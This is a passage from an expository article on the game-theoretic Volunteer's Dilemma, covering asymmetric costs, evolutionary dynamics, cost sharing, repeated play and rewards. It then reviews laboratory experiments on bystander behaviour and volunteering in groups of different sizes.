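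F = [(c₁/b₁)(c₂/b₂)…(cₙ/bₙ)]^(1/(n−1)).

Dividing F by the product of the other players' q, which is cᵢ/bᵢ, leaves the player's own:

qᵢ = F × bᵢ/cᵢ.

The player with the highest b/c therefore volunteers least. If everyone has the same b, that is the player with the lowest cost.

In one example, two players each gain 10 if at least one volunteers, and volunteering costs the "strong" player 3 and the "weak" player 6. The strong player is indifferent between volunteering and holding back only if the weak one holds back 30 per cent of the time, and the weak player only if the strong one holds back 60 per cent of the time. So the strong player volunteers 40 per cent of the time, the weak player 70 per cent, and nobody volunteers in 18 per cent of rounds. Each player's cost affects only the other's behaviour, so cutting the strong player's cost to 1 raises the weak player's rate to 90 per cent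 and leaves the strong player's at 40 per cent.

Diekmann calls this "very paradoxical". In his example, three bystanders see someone drowning in a lake, and only one of the bystanders can swim. With costs of 4 for the swimmer and 5 for the others, and b = 10, the swimmer jumps in 21 per cent of the time and each non-swimmer 37 per cent. With four non-swimmers instead of two, the swimmer jumps in only 0.6 per cent of the time.

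With five non-swimmers this equilibrium no longer exists, because the swimmer's q would have to exceed 1. Kawagoe, Matsubae and colleagues, in *Asymmetric Volunteer's Dilemma Game*, give the general condition. For one strong player and n − 1 weak ones, a mixture of all n players requires

(b/c of a weak player)^(n−1) > (b/c of the strong player)^(n−2).

Two players always satisfy it, but larger groups do so only if the strong player's advantage is small enough.

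The equilibria with a single volunteer remain, but inequality now gives players a reason to expect one of them. Thomas Schelling's theory of focal points suggests the one where the strong player volunteers, because that player stands out. John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten's criterion of risk dominance gives the same answer. Under this criterion, the safer equilibrium to expect is the one with the larger product of the losses each player would suffer by departing from it. When the strong player volunteers, that player would lose 7 by stopping and the weak player would lose 6 by joining in, for a product of 42. When the weak player volunteers, the corresponding losses are 4 and 3, for a product of 12. Diekmann calls this result the "strength of weakness", since the weak player gets 10 and the strong player gets 7.

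### Which equilibrium evolution selects

He, Wang and Li (2014), in *Evolutionary Stability in the Asymmetric Volunteer's Dilemma*, put strong and weak players in separate populations, each of which evolves by the replicator equation. In the two-player example, let x be the share of volunteers among strong players and y the share among weak ones. Then

dx/dt = x(1 − x)[10(1 − y) − 3]
dy/dt = y(1 − y)[10(1 − x) − 6].

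Neither population changes at x = 0.4 and y = 0.7, Diekmann's equilibrium, but the equilibrium is unstable. If slightly more than 40 per cent of strong players volunteer, weak players do better by not volunteering. As fewer weak players volunteer, strong players gain more by volunteering, so x rises further. This doesn't happen in a single population because volunteers meet each other more often as they become more common, whereas here strong players never meet each other.

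The populations therefore end up with either all the strong players volunteering and none of the weak, or the reverse, depending on where they start. If both populations start with the same share of volunteers, the strong players become the volunteers, whatever that share is. The weak players become the volunteers only if their starting share is far enough above the strong players' share.

In larger groups, He and colleagues assume that all the weak players use the same strategy. Two outcomes can then be stable. In the first, the strong player always volunteers and the group never fails. In the second, the strong player never volunteers and each weak player volunteers with some probability. With one strong player (cost 4) and two weak ones (cost 5), that probability is one half, so the group fails in a quarter of rounds. The strong player still doesn't volunteer, because doing so would gain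 it only 2.5 on average and cost it 4. If its cost fell below 2.5, it would start to volunteer, and only the first outcome would be stable. Kawagoe and colleagues overlook this condition and treat the second outcome as an equilibrium at any cost to the strong player. With costs of 4 and 5, the second outcome also disappears in groups of six or more, because the weak players would fail often enough to make volunteering worthwhile for the strong player.

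He and colleagues use the model to explain why queens police eggs in some social insects and workers do in others. They suggest the starting point might depend on inheritance or on the environment individuals grow up in. This is possible, but the costs of policing to queens and workers could also differ between species, and the model alone can't distinguish between the two explanations.

The starting point matters less if players keep making mistakes, because mistakes occasionally move a group from one equilibrium to another. Over time, the group spends most of its time in the equilibrium that is hardest to leave. In *An evolutionary analysis of the volunteer's dilemma*, Myatt and Wallace (2008) study this process when players make a mistake less often the more it reduces their payoff. They find that the player who volunteers in the long run need not be the one with the lowest cost of volunteering.

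For example, suppose Ann gains 4 from the good and can provide it at a cost of 3, while Bob gains 20 and can provide it at a cost of 5. If Ann is the volunteer, she loses only 1 by stopping, so she will stop by mistake fairly often, and Bob will then take over. If Bob is the volunteer, he would lose 15 by stopping. It is more likely that Ann will volunteer unnecessarily, at a cost of 3, and that Bob will then stop. A mistake that costs 3 is rarer than one that costs 1, so Bob provides the good most of the time, although Ann could provide it at a lower cost. When two players gain equally from the good, the same comparison always favours the player with the lower cost. This fits Myatt and Wallace's finding that the good tends to cost less to provide when the players who value it more also have lower costs.

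### Waiting for someone else

People at a lake can also watch to see whether anyone else moves. In a waiting game, someone eventually volunteers, and the loss comes from delay. Suppose each minute without the good costs every player d. A player who waits one more moment pays for the delay but may be spared the cost c if somebody else steps forward. These balance when the other players, taken together, volunteer at a rate of d/c per minute. The average delay for a group of n identical players is then

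(n − 1)/n × c/d.

With b = 10, c = 3 and d = 1, a pair waits 1.5 minutes on average for a volunteer, and a group of ten waits 2.7. Each player's average payoff is still 7, as in the game without waiting. Larger groups now take longer to get a volunteer instead of failing more often to get one.

Jeroen Weesie analysed this "volunteer's timing dilemma" in 1993 and found that unequal costs remove the delay, because the player with most to gain volunteers at once. Suppose the good loses value over time. At some point it is worth less than 6 but more than 3, so the weak player in the earlier example would no longer provide it, but the strong player still would. Just before that point, the weak player does better to wait. The strong player can foresee this, gains nothing by delaying, and so acts immediately. This reasoning selects a single equilibrium from many, but the experimental subjects in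 *Volunteering a Public Service* did not treat it as the obvious way to play. Shi (2025), in *Dynamic Volunteer's Dilemma With Procrastinators*, gives another reason for delay. Volunteering has an immediate cost and a later benefit, and some players give too much weight to the present.

The argument also assumes that players know each other's costs. Weesie (1994) drops this assumption in *Incomplete Information and Timing in the Volunteer's Dilemma* and finds that larger groups may succeed more often if players are uncertain enough about each other.

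This can happen even without waiting. Suppose b = 10 and each player's cost is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10, and known only to that player. Each player volunteers if their cost is below some cutoff. In pairs the cutoff is 5, and 25 per cent of pairs fail. In groups of ten the cutoff falls to about 1.8, so each player is less likely to volunteer, but only 14 per cent of groups fail. About 5 per cent of groups of fifty fail. A large group is likely to include somebody whose cost is close to zero, an advantage it lacks when all costs are equal and known.

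### Sharing the cost

Weesie and Franzen divide the cost c equally among the volunteers, so each of the m volunteers bears c/m. With b = 10 and c = 3, the two-player payoffs are as follows.

| | Other volunteers | Other does not |
|---|---|---|
| Volunteer | 8.5 | 7 |
| Do not volunteer | 10 | 0 |

If the other player volunteers with probability x, volunteering earns 7 + 1.5x and holding back earns 10x. These are equal at x = 7/8.5, or 82 per cent. In general,

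x = 2(b − c)/(2b − c).

In pairs, cost sharing raises each player's chance of volunteering from 70 to 82 per cent, doubling the odds, and cuts the chance that neither volunteers from 9 to 3.1 per cent. The average payoff rises from 7 to 8.2, which, unlike in the basic game, is more than players can guarantee themselves by always volunteering. Weesie and Franzen see this as a stronger reason to expect equilibrium play.

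They also consider a lottery in which one randomly chosen volunteer pays everything. The average cost is the same, so selection on average payoffs would treat the two rules alike. People who dislike risk, however, should volunteer less under the lottery. (Bergstrom and colleagues charged only the first volunteer and used a lottery to break ties.)

Equal sharing doesn't reverse the effect of group size on failures, but Amir, Machowska and Tian (2025) show in *The Volunteer's Dilemma with Cost Synergies* that a steeper fall in costs can. In their model, each additional volunteer multiplies every volunteer's cost by the same fraction. If that fraction is 0.3, b = 10 and a lone volunteer's cost is 3, then two volunteers have a cost of 0.9 each and three have a cost of 0.27 each. The total cost falls from 3 to 1.8 to 0.81, whereas under equal sharing it stays at 3. The next table compares failure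 rates under the three rules.

| Group size | Each volunteer pays 3 | Volunteers split 3 equally | Costs fall steeply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9% | 3.1% | 1.3% |
| 5 | 22% | 8.7% | 2.1% |
| 10 | 26% | 10.7% | 2.0% |
| 50 | 29% | 12.3% | 1.9% |
| Very large | 30% | 12.7% | 1.8% |

In the last column, failures rise at first and then decline slightly. Whether larger groups fail more often depends on the cost. If the cost is 5 for a lone volunteer and 2.5 each for two, failures rise from 11 per cent in pairs to 25 per cent in very large groups. If it is 1 for a lone volunteer and 0.1 each for two, pairs fail about once in 8,000 rounds and larger groups even less often. In every case, individuals volunteer less in larger groups.

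A group with steeply falling costs may also do better at the mixed equilibrium than with a single volunteer. In the pair from the table, players average 8.86 at the mixed equilibrium, 8.5 if exactly one volunteers, and 9.1 if both do. Amir and colleagues suggest naval patrols against pirates and employees who report wrongdoing as examples. It is harder to retaliate against twenty whistleblowers than against one. But they chose the exact formula partly because it makes the mathematics tractable. It implies that the total cost falls almost to zero in a large enough coalition, which would be unusual for a naval patrol.

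### Reciprocity and taking turns

When the same players meet repeatedly, they face different problems in the two games. In the donation game they are tempted to defect, but reciprocity can overcome this. Suppose another round follows with probability δ and both players cooperate until one defects, after which neither cooperates again. With b = 10 and c = 3, a defector gets 10 once, while a cooperator gets a total of 7/(1 − δ) on average. Cooperating is at least as good as defecting if δ is at least c/b, or 0.3.

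In the Volunteer's Dilemma, two players do best by taking turns volunteering, so that each earns 10 in one round and 7 in the next, an average of 8.5. Taking turns cooperating in the donation game would earn each player an average of only 3.5, half as much as mutual cooperation.

Taking turns also needs no threat of punishment. Having one volunteer is already an equilibrium of a single round, so neither player gains by breaking the rotation, however unlikely another round is. The players do need a way to start, such as randomizing until one of them volunteers alone, and a way to track whose turn it is. Kloosterman and Mago (2023), in *The infinitely repeated volunteer's dilemma*, found that turn-taking was the dominant pattern among people with equal costs.

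A rotation is vulnerable to a player who holds out for a better arrangement. If refusing once made the other player volunteer in every later round, the holdout would lose 7 now and save 3 on each of its later turns, which is worthwhile if δ is above about 0.84. A long future therefore helps reciprocity in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but in the Volunteer's Dilemma it can make holding out worthwhile if the other player is willing to give in.

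Unequal costs make rotation inefficient. If volunteering has a cost of 3 for the strong player and 6 for the weak player, the pair earns 17 per round when the strong player always volunteers and an average of 15.5 when they alternate. But the strong player averages 8.5 under rotation and only 7 as the permanent volunteer, so the strong player prefers rotation while the weak player prefers that the strong player always volunteer.

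When volunteers split a fixed total cost equally, any number of volunteers above zero is efficient, as Amir, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *On the repeated volunteer's dilemma with equal cost sharing*. They ask how patient players must be to sustain each number of volunteers in repeated play. Sustaining one volunteer requires no patience, sustaining two requires the most, and the requirement then falls as more join.

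A simple punishment produces the same pattern. Suppose that m players, where m is at least 2, volunteer in every round, and anyone who drops out has to be the only volunteer from then on. The dropout saves c/m once, because the others still provide the good, but then bears the full cost c instead of c/m in every later round. A player does at least as well by continuing to volunteer if δ is at least 1/m, which is 0.5 for two volunteers and 0.1 for ten. The 2026 paper concludes that the best arrangement is for everybody to volunteer, because it is also the fairest. With shared costs, the repeated Volunteer's Dilemma thus resembles the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, because in both, universal cooperation depends on the threat of punishment.

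### Rewarding volunteers

Players who meet only once can't reciprocate, but an outside body can pay them to volunteer. Chen, Gross and Dieckmann (2013), in *Shared rewarding overcomes defection traps in generalized volunteer's dilemmas*, add a fixed reward, s, that the volunteers in each group divide equally. The reward matters most when the good needs several volunteers (k ≥ 2), because rare volunteers can't spread without it. A rare volunteer has nobody to share the reward with, so volunteering can begin to spread once s exceeds c. If everybody volunteers, each gets only s/n. As long as this is less than c, non-volunteers can invade, and the two types coexist.

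In the earlier example with n = 5, k = 2, b = 10 and c = 3, volunteers die out if they start below 10.4 per cent of the population and otherwise settle at 45 per cent. A reward of 2 lowers the threshold to 3 per cent and raises the settled share to 52 per cent. A reward of 4 removes the threshold, so any population that contains volunteers reaches 59 per cent, and the share of groups that fail falls from 26 to 10 per cent. Chen and colleagues note that the dynamics are the same if all group members fund the reward equally. With a reward of 4, the average payoff after this levy rises from 6.1 to 7.3, though the model doesn't include the cost of collecting it.

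A reward that is large enough to attract volunteers may still be too small to produce the good. If the same group needs four volunteers and the reward is 4, a population that starts with almost no volunteers settles at about 17 per cent, and groups get the good less than 1 per cent of the time. Populations that start above 31 per cent instead reach a second stable mixture at 93 per cent. Raising the reward to 4.2 removes the lower mixture, so every population with some volunteers ends up at about 94 per cent. A reward of 4.2 is small compared with the combined cost of 15 to five volunteers.

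A temporary change in group size can have the same effect. Suppose the reward stays at 0.8 per member, so the total grows with the group. A population stuck at 17 per cent volunteering in groups of five will climb to about 80 per cent if groups grow to six. If groups then shrink back to five, volunteering rises to 93 per cent instead of returning to 17, because the population is now above the 31 per cent limit. Much of this depends on the larger total reward, so it doesn't contradict the earlier result that larger groups have fewer volunteers when nothing else changes.

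Chen and colleagues also report that many-player Prisoner's Dilemmas need much higher rewards to reach substantial cooperation, which they attribute to the linear benefits in those games. In a linear game, the reward has to cover a contributor's whole net loss at every level of cooperation. In a threshold game, once volunteers are common, the chance of completing the group offsets part of the cost of volunteering. But the comparison depends on the size of the net loss. In the five-player linear game from the first section, a contributor loses only 1, and a shared reward of 4 would sustain 80 per cent contributors, more than the 59 per cent in the game that needs two volunteers.

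## Laboratory experiments with people

The mixed equilibrium predicts that individuals will volunteer less in larger groups and when volunteering costs more, and that larger groups will fail more often because no one volunteers. In experiments with people, the first prediction usually holds in groups of up to about a dozen. The evidence on cost is mixed. The prediction that larger groups fail more often fits the results poorly, because groups of fifteen or more nearly always get a volunteer.

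### Staged emergencies

The psychologists Darley and Latané (1968), in *Bystander intervention in emergencies*, let one subject at a time overhear what seemed to be an epileptic seizure. Some subjects believed that nobody else had heard it, and others believed that one or four other people had. The more bystanders they thought there were, the less likely they were to report the seizure.

*Yes, I'll do it* (Kopányi-Peuker, 2018) points out that each session had only one real subject, so the experiment didn't show how often a whole group would fail. If we assume that bystanders decide independently, a group of five would report the fit 99 per cent of the time even if each member reported it only about 60 per cent of the time, according to *Revisiting the volunteer's dilemma* (Guha, 2020). Diekmann noticed this conflict with his model when he introduced the game in 1985.

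Bystanders may hold back for reasons other than free riding, which means wanting the victim to be helped but hoping someone else will do it. *The Volunteer's Dilemma explains the Bystander Effect* (Campos-Mercade, 2020) lists three such reasons from psychology: people may fear looking foolish if there is no emergency, take other people's inaction as a sign that nothing is wrong, or feel less responsible when others are present. Staged emergencies fit the Volunteer's Dilemma only if bystanders care about the victim, because helping brings them no material benefit.

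Campos-Mercade therefore designed a laboratory emergency in which everyone knew exactly how much help the victim needed. Eighty people took part. In each round, a "victim" started with 20 points and lost one every second until a bystander helped or 20 seconds had passed. A bystander who helped lost 4 of their 24 points. The stakes were low, since 4 points were worth one Danish krone, or about 14 euro cents. Each bystander chose in advance how long to wait before helping if nobody else had.

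| Number of bystanders | Bystanders who help at once | Bystanders who never help | Victims who get help | Average time until help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61% | 25% | 75% | 5.6 seconds |
| 2 | 18% | 29% | 93% | 4.2 seconds |
| 4 | 11% | 35% | 98% | 3.2 seconds |

The average time counts victims who got no help as waiting 20 seconds.

Individuals waited longer to help when there were more bystanders, as a timed version of the Volunteer's Dilemma predicts. Most postponed helping rather than refusing, which suggests that they wanted the victim to get help but hoped somebody else would provide it. Victims with more bystanders got help more often, although the model predicts that they should get it less often and later. They also got help sooner on average, but the differences in time were not statistically significant.

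### Games played for money

In the standard game, unlike in these emergencies, volunteering can benefit even people who care only about themselves. Franzen (1995), in *Group Size and One-Shot Collective Action*, asked 203 people to choose whether to volunteer in groups of 2 to 101. Kopányi-Peuker reports that Franzen paid them afterwards, though other accounts describe the payments as hypothetical. People volunteered less in larger groups, but the rate did not fall steadily and was higher than predicted. According to Guha, groups of more than nine always got the public good.

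Goeree, Holt and Smith (2017), in *An Experimental Examination of the Volunteer's Dilemma*, had people play 20 rounds in groups of 2, 3, 6, 9 or 12. Everybody earned 1 if somebody volunteered and 0.2 if nobody did, and volunteering cost c = 0.2. The benefit b was therefore 0.8, and c/b was 0.25. People volunteered less often in larger groups, but larger groups also ended up without a volunteer less often.

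Kopányi-Peuker tested much larger groups. In Amsterdam and Valencia, 648 people each made a single decision in groups of 3, 15, 39 or about 100. The benefit was €10, and volunteering cost either €5 or €8. The next table compares the results with the mixed equilibrium. It also includes the pairs and groups of six from Healy and Pate's *Cost asymmetry and incomplete information in a volunteer's dilemma experiment* (2018), as Guha reports them, and the equal-cost groups from Przepiorka and Diekmann's *Heterogeneous groups overcome the diffusion of responsibility problem in social norm enforcement* (2018). The last column gives the failure rate expected if people volunteered independently at the observed rate.

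| Experiment | c/b | Group size | Volunteers, predicted | Volunteers, observed | Failures, predicted | Failures, from observed volunteering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healy and Pate | 0.25 | 2 | 75% | 51% | 6% | 24% |
| | 0.25 | 6 | 24% | 26% | 19% | 17% |
| Przepiorka and Diekmann | 0.5 | 2 | 50% | 47% | 25% | 28% |
| | 0.5 | 5 | 16% | 24% | 42% | 25% |
| Kopányi-Peuker, €5 | 0.5 | 3 | 29% | 31% | 35% | 33% |
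| | 0.5 | 15 | 4.8% | 20% | 48% | 3.5% |
| | 0.5 | 39 | 1.8% | 23% | 49% | under 0.1% |
| | 0.5 | 103 | 0.7% | 21% | 50% | under 0.1% |
| Kopányi-Peuker, €8 | 0.8 | 3 | 11% | 20% | 72% | 51% |
| | 0.8 | 15 | 1.6% | 11% | 79% | 17% |
| | 0.8 | 39 | 0.6% | 23% | 80% | under 0.1% |
| | 0.8 | 92 | 0.2% | 18% | 80% | under 0.1% |

In Kopányi-Peuker's experiment, groups of three failed 33 per cent of the time at the lower cost and 59 per cent at the higher cost. None of the sixteen larger groups failed. This was partly luck, since with 11 per cent volunteering, six groups of fifteen people would all succeed only about one time in three. But at the equilibrium rates of volunteering, about half of the larger low-cost groups and four fifths of the larger high-cost groups should have failed.

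People earned more than they would have at equilibrium, even though most of the volunteers in large groups were unnecessary. In groups of fifteen where volunteering had a high cost, the average payoff was about €9.10, compared with €2 at equilibrium. In groups of three, people volunteered at closer to the predicted rate and did not earn significantly more than at equilibrium.

In Kopányi-Peuker's experiment, the higher cost reduced volunteering from 31 to 20 per cent in groups of three and from 20 to 11 per cent in groups of fifteen, which is a larger fall in proportion. Kopányi-Peuker concludes that cost matters only in groups of three, but the evidence for the two effects is similarly weak (p = 0.07 and p = 0.10), so it doesn't support treating one as real and the other as absent. The claim that cost mattered little in the largest groups is better supported, although the experiment had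 only one group for each combination of size and cost there.

People in these experiments generally volunteer less than predicted where the predicted rate is high and more than predicted where it is low, and a good explanation should cover both cases. Researchers often summarize the results by saying that people volunteer too much, which is true of large groups but not of every small one. Healy and Pate's pairs volunteered much less than predicted and, judging by their rate of volunteering, ended up with no volunteer almost four times as often as predicted.

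Murnighan and colleagues (1993), in *The Volunteer Dilemma*, also asked participants about groups that needed several volunteers. For a fixed group size, people volunteered more as the required number rose. But the scenarios were hypothetical, so nobody risked money by volunteering in a group that might have too few volunteers.

### Noisy choice

Goeree and colleagues explain their results by allowing for noise in people's decisions. In the standard equilibrium, players always choose the better option, however small its advantage. In a "quantal response equilibrium", they choose it more often the larger its advantage, but sometimes choose the worse one. If volunteering earns D more on average than holding back, a player volunteers with probability

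1/(1 + e^(−λD)),

where λ measures how strongly payoffs influence choices. At λ = 0, people volunteer half the time regardless of payoffs. As λ rises, their behaviour approaches the mixed equilibrium. D itself depends on how often the other players volunteer, so at equilibrium the probability in the formula must match the rate of volunteering used to calculate D.

The value of λ that best fits the experiment is about 11. A later reanalysis, *Application: Quantal Response Equilibrium and the Volunteer's Dilemma*, gets nearly the same value with a different statistical method. The noisy-choice figures in the table are the volunteering rates from that fitted model and the failure rates they imply, not observed rates.

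| Group size | Volunteers, mixed equilibrium | Volunteers, noisy choice | Failures, mixed equilibrium | Failures, noisy choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 75% | 67% | 6% | 11% |
| 3 | 50% | 50% | 12.5% | 12.5% |
| 6 | 24% | 31% | 19% | 11% |
| 9 | 16% | 24% | 21% | 9% |
| 12 | 12% | 20% | 22% | 7% |

Random error in people's choices moves the rate of volunteering towards 50 per cent, so it reduces volunteering in pairs, increases it in groups of six or more, and has no effect in groups of three, where the predicted rate is already 50 per cent. This also fits the pattern across the other experiments.

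Noise also sets a minimum rate of volunteering in very large groups. When somebody else is almost certain to volunteer, a volunteer just loses c, so D is close to −c. With λ = 11 and c = 0.2, about 10 per cent of people would still volunteer, however large the group. If the share of volunteers stays constant, failure becomes less likely as the group grows. This minimum rate could explain why, as Campos-Mercade notes, experiments with up to 300 people found that group size has no effect on volunteering in very large groups.

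The same reasoning implies that cost should still matter in very large groups. If 21 per cent volunteer when it costs €5, the formula predicts that about 11 per cent will volunteer when it costs €8. Kopányi-Peuker found 18 per cent in the group of 92 and 23 per cent in the high-cost group of 39. Two groups are too few to rule out noisy choice, but the results are evidence against it as a full explanation.

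People also differ from each other more than the model allows. If everyone were equally noisy, individuals would volunteer at similar rates over 20 rounds. Goeree and colleagues found much more variation and extended the model to include personal tastes. Some people may get a "warm glow" from volunteering, while others may dislike volunteering when somebody else has also done so. Guha reports that in their larger groups, some people always volunteered and others never did.

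Noise could also affect whether an attempt to volunteer succeeds. *Fact-Finding in Social Networks* suggests that remembering to contribute or avoiding a mistake may take effort, and that people may put in too little to be sure of success. In that model, a larger group can fail more or less often, depending on how quickly extra effort improves the chance of success. The model is therefore compatible with the experiments, but hard to refute unless somebody measures effort.

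### Concern for others and differences between people

People might also volunteer because they value the benefit to the rest of the group. The formula for relatives can test this if r instead measures how much a player values another member's gain compared with their own. With complete concern for others (r = 1), the formula predicts 22 per cent volunteers in a group of fifteen with a cost of €5, close to the 20 per cent that Kopányi-Peuker observed. In a group of 103, however, it predicts only 5 per cent, while 21 per cent volunteered. Even complete concern for others therefore can't explain the rate of volunteering in the largest groups, because somebody else would almost certainly provide the benefit anyway.

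*Expectations and Decisions in the Volunteer's Dilemma* reports a more direct test in pairs. Researchers asked 250 students to imagine a game in which a volunteer received one electric shock, but each player received two if neither volunteered. When the other player was a close friend or relative, 87 per cent volunteered, compared with 68 per cent when it was a superficial acquaintance. The rate for friends and relatives exceeded the 75 per cent expected at equilibrium from players who care equally about both players' shocks, and the rate for acquaintances exceeded the 50 per cent expected from players who care only about their own. The shocks were imaginary, which may have made volunteering easier.

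Unlike concern for others, a warm glow comes from the act of helping itself, even when the help is unnecessary. People motivated by it should therefore have helped immediately in Campos-Mercade's experiment, however many bystanders there were. If a quarter of people were like this, they alone would ensure immediate help for 25 per cent of victims with one bystander, 44 per cent with two and 68 per cent with four. Instead, immediate help was less common when there was more than one bystander, and nobody helped immediately in every round. In another experiment, however, Bergstrom and colleagues classified between 15 and 36 per cent of people as wanting to be the helper themselves. A warm glow seems to motivate some people in some settings, but it doesn't explain Campos-Mercade's results.

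Campos-Mercade instead attributes these results to a minority of selfish bystanders, about 30 per cent of the total, who never help. One selfish bystander is enough to leave a victim without help if no one else is present, but in a group of four, all four must hold back. In pairs, 29 per cent of individuals never helped, and in groups of four, 35 per cent never did. From these rates we would expect 8 and 2 per cent of victims to get no help, which is close to the observed 7 and 2 per cent.

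This explanation doesn't easily apply to the games played for money. Campos-Mercade's selfish bystanders had nothing to gain by helping, but in the standard game a selfish person gains b − c by volunteering when nobody else does. The standard equilibrium already assumes that everyone is selfish, so adding selfish players can't explain why large groups do better than it predicts.

### Ambiguity aversion

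Guha proposes that some people assume the worst when they don't know what others will do. Volunteering guarantees b − c, while holding back might earn nothing, so these people always volunteer as long as b exceeds c. In large groups, everybody else can then free-ride on them. Unlike noisy choice, this explains why cost might matter in small groups but not in large ones. Ordinary players still volunteer sometimes in small groups, and a higher cost discourages them, but it doesn't discourage the people who assume the worst.

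Kopányi-Peuker's questionnaire gives this some support. Volunteers agreed more strongly that they had wanted to ensure their own earnings than that they had wanted to make everybody better off. But the difference was modest, and people may not report their motives accurately.

Guha's model is less successful at explaining why large groups *always* succeed. It assumes that if a tenth of the population is ambiguity-averse, a group of ten is certain to include such a person, but 35 per cent of randomly formed groups of ten would have none. Guha also estimates how common such people are partly from experiments on dividing money, where "maximin" preferences mean wanting to help whoever has least rather than expecting the worst.

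Researchers could test the theory by measuring each person's attitude to ambiguity before the game. If the theory is right, ambiguity-averse people should volunteer more, and in large groups they should be the only volunteers. Until someone does this, the noisy-choice explanation has stronger support, because one value of λ fits all five of Goeree and colleagues' group sizes. The weak effect of cost in very large groups suggests that something else also affects people's choices.

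### The Prisoner's Dilemma and the Volunteer's Dilemma compared

In *Experiments with N-Person Social Traps I*, Rapoport (1988) gave both games to students, professionals, business people, employees and foreign visitors. Some received minimal instructions, and others received full instructions with a warning about the trap. The warning made people cooperate more often, but the difference was slight except in a "strong" version of the Prisoner's Dilemma. A warning may give less guidance in the Volunteer's Dilemma because the best outcome requires most people not to volunteer, whereas everyone can avoid the trap in the Prisoner's Dilemma by cooperating.

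Business people cooperated least and foreign visitors most, although the visitors who chose to take part may have been unusually cooperative. Rapoport also let 60 people organize groups of five that would each have a good chance of winning $1,000, but only 30 of them did.

Franzen found that larger groups reduced volunteering in the Volunteer's Dilemma, while group size had no effect on cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The theory predicts this difference, though it also predicts that nobody will cooperate in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma at any group size. But in *Group size effect on cooperation in one-shot social dilemmas*, Barcelo and Capraro (2015) found that among about 150 people recruited online, cooperation in a Prisoner's Dilemma was lower with eleven players than with two. A group-size effect alone therefore can't show which game people are playing.

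Wang and Yip (2022), in *The foreign language effects on strategic behavior games*, gave both dilemmas to 154 Chinese-speaking students, half in Chinese and half in English. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, 36 per cent chose to confess in Chinese and 21 per cent in English. Wang and Yip count confessing as cooperation, although in the usual version it is defection. In the Volunteer's Dilemma, language affected choices when volunteering meant a dangerous swim to get help, but not when it meant a phone call about a power cut. The games were hypothetical and their stories differed greatly, so comparing the rates can't isolate the effect of the payoffs. A cleaner test would give the same people two games that differ only in what a lone cooperator earns.

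People also tend to expect others to choose as they do. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, this can lead both players to cooperate, which is good for the pair, but in the Volunteer's Dilemma, players do best by making opposite choices. Even so, *Expectations and Decisions in the Volunteer's Dilemma* found that people who volunteered tended to expect the other player to volunteer too.

### Unequal players

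Diekmann's 1993 experiment contradicted the mixed equilibrium's odd prediction that the player with the lowest cost volunteers least. The results were closer to the equilibrium in which the low-cost player volunteers alone, although people still volunteered less in larger groups. Healy and Pate also found that people volunteered less when their own cost was higher. Their subjects volunteered more when the other players' costs were higher, whereas for two-player games the mixed equilibrium predicts less volunteering.

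Przepiorka and Diekmann studied unequal players in a game about punishing theft, with 252 students in Zurich. One player could steal 50 points from each of two or five victims. If any victim paid to punish the thief, all the victims got their points back. In some groups, any victim could punish the thief for 25 points. In the others, punishing cost one "strong" victim 25 points and each "weak" victim 35. The computer formed new groups and assigned new roles after every round.

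In pairs, the mixed equilibrium predicts that strong players volunteer 30 per cent of the time and weak players 50 per cent. In the experiment, strong players volunteered 88 per cent of the time and weak players hardly ever did. In groups of five, strong players volunteered 73 per cent of the time. The evolutionary model by He and colleagues also suggests that the strong player will volunteer in these groups. If the strong player never volunteered, the four weak players would leave the group without a volunteer 62 per cent of the time, which is often enough to make volunteering worthwhile for the strong player.

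The difference between pairs and groups of five shrank with practice. In the last five of the fifteen rounds that Przepiorka and Diekmann mainly analysed, strong players volunteered 90 per cent of the time in pairs and 84 per cent in groups of five. Przepiorka and Diekmann suggest that people in larger groups take longer to notice who has the lowest cost. They looked for this trend only after seeing the results, so it needs a separate test. Overall, unequal groups recovered the money more often than equal ones, even though most of their members faced a higher cost.

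Cramer and colleagues found similar results in an earlier experiment with a staged emergency. Students and trained nurses, each either alone or with another person, heard somebody fall from a ladder. Nurses who were with another person helped as often as people who were alone, but students who were with another person helped less often. The nurses' competence may have made it clear who should act.

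People may also use differences that don't affect the payoffs, such as gender, to coordinate who volunteers. *Gender Differences in Accepting and Receiving Requests for Tasks with Low Promotability* (Babcock, Recalde and colleagues, 2017) found that women volunteered more than men in mixed groups, but at about the same rate as men in single-sex groups. This suggests that men in mixed groups were relying on women to volunteer. Such an expectation can settle who volunteers even if the arrangement is unfair.

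### Repeated play, learning and evolution

Babcock and colleagues put people in groups of three and gave each group two minutes in which any member could volunteer. About 84 per cent of groups got a volunteer, and in about two thirds of these the volunteer waited until the last moments. Otsubo and Rapoport (2008), in *Dynamic Volunteer's Dilemmas over a Finite Horizon*, found that people in groups of nine volunteered earlier than the theory predicted. When the same players meet repeatedly, they can take turns volunteering, as Kloosterman and Mago found among people with equal costs. Players grouped with new strangers each round can't do this, so repetition only gives them a chance to learn.

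These experiments measure how people reason and learn over an hour or two. They don't measure inherited strategies, and the money participants earn doesn't affect how many children they have. They can still test one part of evolutionary game theory, since the replicator equation also describes people who copy whichever strategy earns more.

If people learned by copying higher earners, excess volunteering should disappear. In Kopányi-Peuker's low-cost group of 103, volunteers earned €5 and everyone else earned €10, so such copying would reduce volunteering to about 0.7 per cent. But the group played only once and had no chance to learn. Przepiorka and Diekmann's equal groups of five played 15 rounds, and their rate of volunteering was still 23 per cent in the last five, compared with 16 per cent at equilibrium. Fifteen rounds may be too few, or people may learn in some other way.

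Tutić (2014) analyses another way of learning in *Procedurally rational volunteers*. As Guha describes it, players try each option and then stick with the one that earned more. A player therefore becomes a permanent volunteer only if nobody else volunteered on the occasion when they held back. If newcomers to a large population all learn this way, the share of volunteers, x, settles where

x = (1 − x)^(n−1).

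This rule predicts 38 per cent volunteers in groups of three, 13 per cent in groups of fifteen and 3 per cent in groups of 100. The chance that no one volunteers falls from 24 to 12 to 3 per cent, whereas under the replicator equation it rises with group size. The cost of volunteering does not appear in the formula, because a player who has tried each option once compares only which earned more, not by how much. The rule still predicts too few volunteers in the largest groups, but it shows that the same payoffs can lead to different shares of volunteers among learners and in evolving populations.

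## Experiments with microbes and fish

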